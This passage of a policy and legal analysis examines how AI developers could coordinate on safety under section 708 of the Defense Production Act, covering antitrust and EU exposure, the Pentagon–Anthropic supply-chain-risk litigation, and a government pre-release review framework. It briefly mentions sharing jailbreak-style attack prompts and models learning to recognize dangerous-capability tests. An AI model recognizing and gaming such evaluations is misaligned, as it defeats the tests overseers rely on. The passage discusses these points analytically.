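Attack methods are harder to fit into these categories. If a university researcher finds a prompt that gets several models to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, the prompt may not be any company's business information. To keep it secret, the government would have to classify it or find another law that protects it. The government can generally classify only information it owns, produces or controls. A 2002 law protects infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give to Homeland Security, but while that might cover a prompt about the power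 grid, it probably wouldn't cover one about a virus. The sponsor should settle this before the first report arrives, because the public can inspect any report the sponsor has no legal basis to withhold.

The drafting meetings need particular care because they must be transcribed verbatim. Participants could agree in those meetings on what kinds of methods they will exchange, without describing any of them. The companies could give the methods themselves to a few government testers with security clearances, who would try them on each company's model and tell that company the result. This would also keep rivals from learning how good one another's unreleased models are. This arrangement would be slower than letting the engineers talk to each other, and it would make the government's computers an attractive target for spies.

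### Working at the speed of AI

The nuclear agreement took eleven months to produce its first plans, not counting the work that comes before the President acts. For munitions, the Pentagon took nine months to reach the presidential finding, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). An AI agreement that began with a similar debate inside the government could easily take more than a year and a half, and by then the companies might have replaced the models that raised the concern.

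The sponsor could save time by writing the plan around what a model can do instead of naming models. A plan that covers any model able to shut down the grid would not become outdated when a developer releases a new version. It would still become outdated if the test for that ability stopped working, for example because every model had learned to recognize the test.

Updating the plan quickly, for example to add a new test, may be difficult. The sponsor can modify a plan at any time, but a modification also ends antitrust protection for later conduct. Congress therefore presumably meant this power for narrowing an agreement, and a company would be unwise to rely on it to broaden one. AI companies will probably need a new necessity finding, as the nuclear consortium did, each time they want to do something new.

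Once a plan is in force, companies can coordinate quickly under it if the government provides the staff. A company that finds a dangerous flaw at night could post it to a shared channel that federal employees monitor around the clock, and engineers could start talking once a federal employee joined the call. Without that staffing, they would have to either wait for an official or risk losing their antitrust defense.

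### What the defense would leave exposed

Even a perfectly run agreement would protect the companies only against American antitrust law. The European Union's competition rules prohibit agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment," which almost exactly describes a pause. These rules can apply to American companies that carry out an agreement in Europe, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

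In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers could fairly argue that their agreement would improve safety, unlike the carmakers' agreement, which left exhaust dirtier than it could have been. But the case shows that the Commission will treat an agreement to limit technical development as a serious violation even without price fixing.

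European law can exempt an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. Felstead quotes a 2023 EU regulation that supports joint research by companies with complementary skills, so the warning agreement should be fairly safe. The same regulation generally does not exempt agreements that limit output or sales. The companies also could not argue in their defense that the US government had forced them, because a section 708 agreement is voluntary. They would need separate legal advice in Britain and in every other large market where they sell.

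In the United States, developers could still face other kinds of lawsuits. Section 708 protects against FTC claims of unfair methods of competition but not claims of deceptive practices. If a developer told subscribers that a new model was weeks away when it had already joined a pause, the agreement would not protect it from a deception case. Investors could sue over similar statements. A business customer that had paid for the delayed model could sue for breach of contract, and Section 708's defense against contract claims applies only in an emergency.

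The agreement could help some plaintiffs. If hackers used a model to black out a city after the model's developer had received a warning about the weakness they exploited, plaintiffs could use the agreement's records to show what the developer knew and when. Section 707 of the Act, which protects people who comply with government orders, would probably not protect the developer, because a voluntary agreement is not an order. A developer might also break export rules if it sent attack methods to a rival's foreign employees.

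A section 708 agreement would not bind developers abroad. Section 708 does not expressly exclude foreign companies, and the nuclear consortium accepts American companies with foreign parents. But the US government is unlikely to invite a Chinese developer to a meeting about attacks on the American grid, and that developer would have little reason to come. Anthropic's condition for pausing is that other frontier developers verifiably stop too. A section 708 agreement could meet that condition only for the companies that joined it. To cover the others, governments would have to negotiate with one another and find a way to check that everyone had stopped.

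## What companies would give up in independence from government

Companies in a section 708 agreement depend on the government throughout, because officials start the agreement, supervise it and can end it at any time without giving a reason.

An agency that loses interest can also stop the work without ending the agreement, by not sending the required federal employee to meetings. The companies would still have an approved agreement, but they could not use it without antitrust risk.

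### A disagreement halfway through

Suppose five developers join an agreement like the release agreement described earlier, sponsored by the Commerce Department. They promise to release a model only if its filters let through at most one dangerous answer per thousand attempts. A year later, Commerce decides that American companies are losing too many customers because of the filters, and it loosens the limit to one in a hundred. One of the five thinks this is reckless.

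That developer can object at the meeting, but the official makes the final decision. It can keep the stricter filters for its own models, because antitrust law does not stop a company from taking precautions on its own. But it might then lose customers to the other four, which is the problem the agreement was supposed to solve. It cannot safely ask them to keep the old limit, because a side deal would fall outside the approved plan.

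A developer could also leave the agreement. Section 708 contains nothing about leaving, though FEMA's pandemic agreement allowed it on 15 days' notice. A developer that left could not take back what it had already told its rivals and the government, and it would probably still have to keep its records for the agencies to inspect.

Suppose Commerce ends the agreement while all five developers are holding back new models. Their delays up to that day remain protected, but each must then decide on its own whether to release. If all five keep waiting, a plaintiff could argue that they are still following the old agreement, now without antitrust protection. Careful lawyers would tell each company to stop discussing the subject with the others and to write down its own reasons for waiting. Some might advise an early release to reduce the legal risk. The government could therefore speed up releases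 by withdrawing protection, without ordering any company to release a model.

A developer could ask a court to restore the agreement, but it would have little legal basis for doing so, because section 708 sets no standard that officials must meet before ending one. In practice, a company's independence would depend largely on how officials treat it when it refuses a request.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

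The best recent evidence comes from a contract dispute that did not involve section 708. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military usage terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

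In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits on the use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. He also thought AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

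Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. Or he might instead use the DPA to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, while using the DPA implied that it was too important to do without.

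Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for the Pentagon and some others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phaseout. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

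He formalized the designation on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here." Anthropic received its designation letter the same day. The company says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

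### The power Hegseth threatened to use

Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. The government regularly uses Title I to have its orders filled first, but that would only have given the Pentagon faster access to the Claude that Anthropic already sold. To remove the limits, Hegseth needed the broader powers in the same title, which let the President force companies to accept contracts and let him allocate their services on conditions he sets. The government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

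The government would have argued that Claude without the usage terms was the same product under a different contract. Anthropic would have answered that the terms were part of its service and that it sold no version without them. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side was sure to win, but that the broad allocation power slightly favored the government.

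An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to build one might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

Hegseth never issued a DPA order, so no court had to rule on one. He may not have needed to issue one, since Rozenshtein points out that a threat only has to be credible to change a company's behavior. Disobeying a DPA order can be a crime, so Anthropic would probably have obeyed under protest and asked a court for emergency relief.

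Section 708 contains no power of this kind, but joining an agreement would not protect a developer from Title I. A company could share warnings with the Commerce Department and receive a compulsory order from the Pentagon a week later. If the Pentagon had read those warnings, it would know more about what to demand.

### Two courts and two laws

On March 9 Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances and did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

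The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The 2010 law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's whole case for the designation was in a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned of hidden back doors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. But Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government backed away from the claim.

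The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them, and she blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from anyone it liked.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon under the second law, a 2018 statute that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's motives did not matter. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped every new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no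 quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

The two courts disagreed more about why the Pentagon had acted. Katsas found that it was responding to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term. He noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 while the Pentagon kept giving it work, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The timeline supports his account of what started the dispute, but it does not explain why a disagreement over two clauses led to an order for every military contractor to stop dealing with the company.

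Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the 2018 law was aimed at deception. Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,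 2026). Unless the full court rehears the case or the Supreme Court steps in, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force.

### What each side was defending

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this argument after the April ruling, writing that operational control did not belong to "a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda.

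Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander could reasonably worry about depending on a supplier that might object during the next operation.

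Anthropic replied that it had told the Pentagon it had no objection to that use of Claude, and that it had never tried to limit particular operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, a seller may refuse to sell its product for certain purposes, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

The Pentagon's need for dependable software was a good reason to remove Claude from its own systems, but a much weaker one for going further. It doesn't explain why a company that makes boots for the Army should stop using Claude for its payroll. Hegseth's announcement had made no exception for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for such work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

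The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also affect a section 708 agreement. Developers under the release agreement would train or equip their models to refuse certain requests, and a refusal is one way of denying a product's function. If motives do not matter, the Pentagon could call a model with those safeguards a supply chain risk even though the Commerce Department had approved them. That would embarrass the government, but section 708 would not prevent it, because it protects companies only from antitrust claims and some contract claims.

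The dispute does not prove that every sponsor would behave this way. Shipping companies have worked under military agreements for decades, but their interests usually match the military's because the military pays for the ships. An AI developer in a safety agreement would sometimes want to withhold something that another part of the government wanted to buy.

### How voluntary the other arrangements were

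In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. On August 4 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the resulting system at a White House meeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish it.

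Under the reported terms, a developer can hand a nearly finished model to the government for up to 30 days. Officials keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access during the review. This limit could slow the company's work, because engineers who were using the new model to write code might have to go back to an older one for a month.

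The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, using tests that the government may classify. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk." So a developer might not know whether the government expects to see its next model.

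Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, called this a "de facto licensing regime." That goes a little too far, since a license is a legal requirement and the reported framework is voluntary. But by August every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic after it refused a request from the Pentagon. A company that hoped for government contracts would have good reason to accept the review even if it thought the review was useless.

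Smaller developers complained that they did not know the rules because officials had explained the framework to only a handful of companies. The framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. That spares their developers a review, but it might also push customers toward closed models that look government-approved. Some of these developers did not know whether they were allowed to submit a model.

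Joining a section 708 agreement could similarly become less voluntary. The government already gives carriers in the military's sealift agreement priority for peacetime cargo contracts. If it favored members of an AI agreement when it bought AI, a developer with many government customers would find it hard to stay out.

### A monitor that is also investigating

The FTC would help monitor any section 708 agreement among AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported.

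The FTC's access to the agreement's records could make companies less candid. Suppose a developer warns its rivals that its model will give dangerous chemical advice if a request is phrased in a certain way, then advertises the model as safe. The FTC could use the recorded warning in a deceptive advertising case, which section 708 does not protect against. The developer's lawyers might then make its next warning too vague for rivals to act on.

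Participants in an agreement promise in advance to open their records. This adds less exposure than it seems to, because companies under investigation already have to answer subpoenas. But a subpoena usually follows some suspicion, and a company can contest it in court. The FTC could reassure participants by keeping its monitoring staff separate from its investigators, which section 708 neither requires nor forbids. The agency should not promise to ignore evidence of fraud, because customers need protection too.

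### Military aims, secrecy and established companies

An agreement under a defense law could shift safety work toward military needs. Suppose government testers measure how well each model can attack a power grid. A safety official would see a high score as a reason to delay the model, but a military buyer might see a reason to order it. If the Defense Department sponsored the agreement, it would have both interests. An agreement might also ignore harms that the government does not regard as defense problems. Mass surveillance of Americans is an example, because the Pentagon refused to accept a limit on it.

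Defenders of section 708 can answer that the Act also covers civilian dangers such as blackouts, and that a civilian department can be the sponsor. Soldiers also need models that follow instructions and do not fail unpredictably. This answer is good for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where civilian and military aims are close. It does not help with uses that the government wants but a developer considers unsafe, so companies would have to keep their own rules for those.

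Secrecy is harder to avoid, because officials would probably close most meetings. Like the nuclear fuel companies, AI companies would have business secrets to protect, and they would also be discussing methods of attack. If the companies dropped a test, outsiders might not learn whether they did so because it had stopped working or because an important customer's preferred model had failed it.

But the practical alternative to a section 708 agreement may be even less open. Section 708 requires drafting transcripts, a published necessity finding and annual reports to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, objected that only tech companies could see the August framework. Section 708 is clearly more open, although it would lose much of this advantage if Congress passed H.R. 7688 and removed the transcript requirement.

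Established developers would also have an advantage, as the large oil companies did when they advised the government on its emergency plans. If the participants adopted a safety test that cost $2 million per model, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a company with 40 employees might have to drop a product. The largest developers would also know the test best, because their engineers would have helped write it.

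Section 708 makes someone responsible for this problem through its rule on representative membership and its required studies of small businesses, though a study will not help a small developer that goes out of business before the agencies finish it. The August framework has no similar safeguard that is publicly known.

### Would anyone abroad believe it?

Companies might also lose credibility abroad. Suppose American developers told the European Commission that they had paused because a model could shut down a power grid. European officials might ask whether the Pentagon was using the model during the pause, and they could not attend the closed meetings to find out. A Chinese developer would have even less reason to accept the explanation, and might treat the pause as a cover for secret military work.

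Some Americans might be suspicious too. A company that has promised not to help with mass surveillance would have to explain why its staff met regularly with security officials. Its explanation would be easier to believe if the company could point to a published agreement that covered only cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A safety claim could still be more believable coming from a government tester than from the developer, who makes money from the model. Foreign governments could also check the result if the testers published repeatable methods. The harm from losing independence is the most speculative of those considered here, because nobody has tried such an agreement. It would probably be small for an agreement on warnings and much larger for a pause that depended on foreign developers stopping too.

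### Terms that could protect the companies

Many of these losses of independence depend on how officials write the agreement. The table lists some terms companies could ask for before signing. The last column gives a reading of the statute that no court has tested.

| Term | Purpose | Does section 708 permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian sponsor | Puts a department that does not buy weapons in charge | Yes, if a Senate-confirmed official leads the work |
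| Narrow scope | Limits what officials can put on the agenda | Yes |
| Published terms | Lets outsiders see what companies promised | Yes, and much of this is already required |
| Open membership | Admits any developer that meets a published standard | Yes, if the group stays representative |
| Right to leave | Lets a company quit on short notice | Yes, as in FEMA's pandemic agreement |
| Separate usage policies | Leaves each company free to refuse certain uses of its models | Yes |
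| One-year term | Makes officials justify the agreement more often | Yes, because five years is only the maximum |
| Notice before termination | Gives companies time to make their own plans | Only as a promise that officials could probably break |
| No punishment for leaving | Protects a company's other government business | Only as a promise, and it would not bind other departments |
| Company veto over officials | Keeps control with the developers | Probably not, because officials must actively supervise |

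A civilian sponsor would help most with the agenda. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency, whose work the public can see and question, to oversee these models. But a civilian sponsor might still rely on the NSA for classified tests, and the President could move the job to the Pentagon with a short order. Companies could ask for a clause that automatically ends their participation if the sponsor changes.

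A right to leave would protect a company's independence better if the agreement were narrow. A developer that left an agreement covering only cyberattack warnings would lose one channel of information and could keep the rest of its safety program. But leaving an agreement that covered testing, release and training could disrupt the company's whole schedule, which would give officials more power over it. Companies could sign several small agreements instead of one large one, although each would need its own necessity finding.

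They should also decide beforehand what they will do when antitrust protection ends. The plan could require each developer to keep its own written policy on when it will release or delay a model, and to update that policy without consulting the others. If Commerce then ended the agreement, each company could immediately follow its own policy and show a court that it had not copied its rivals. This would be much better than improvising, but some antitrust risk would remain because the policies might look similar after a year of meetings.

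The promise not to punish a company for leaving is the hardest to secure. Even if the Commerce Department put it in the agreement and kept its word, it could not stop Hegseth from canceling a contract or Trump from ordering agencies to stop using a company's models. Anthropic challenged both kinds of decision in court, and months later it had won in one court and lost in another. Section 708 does not currently forbid agencies from considering a company's refusal or departure when they award contracts, but Congress could amend it to do so.
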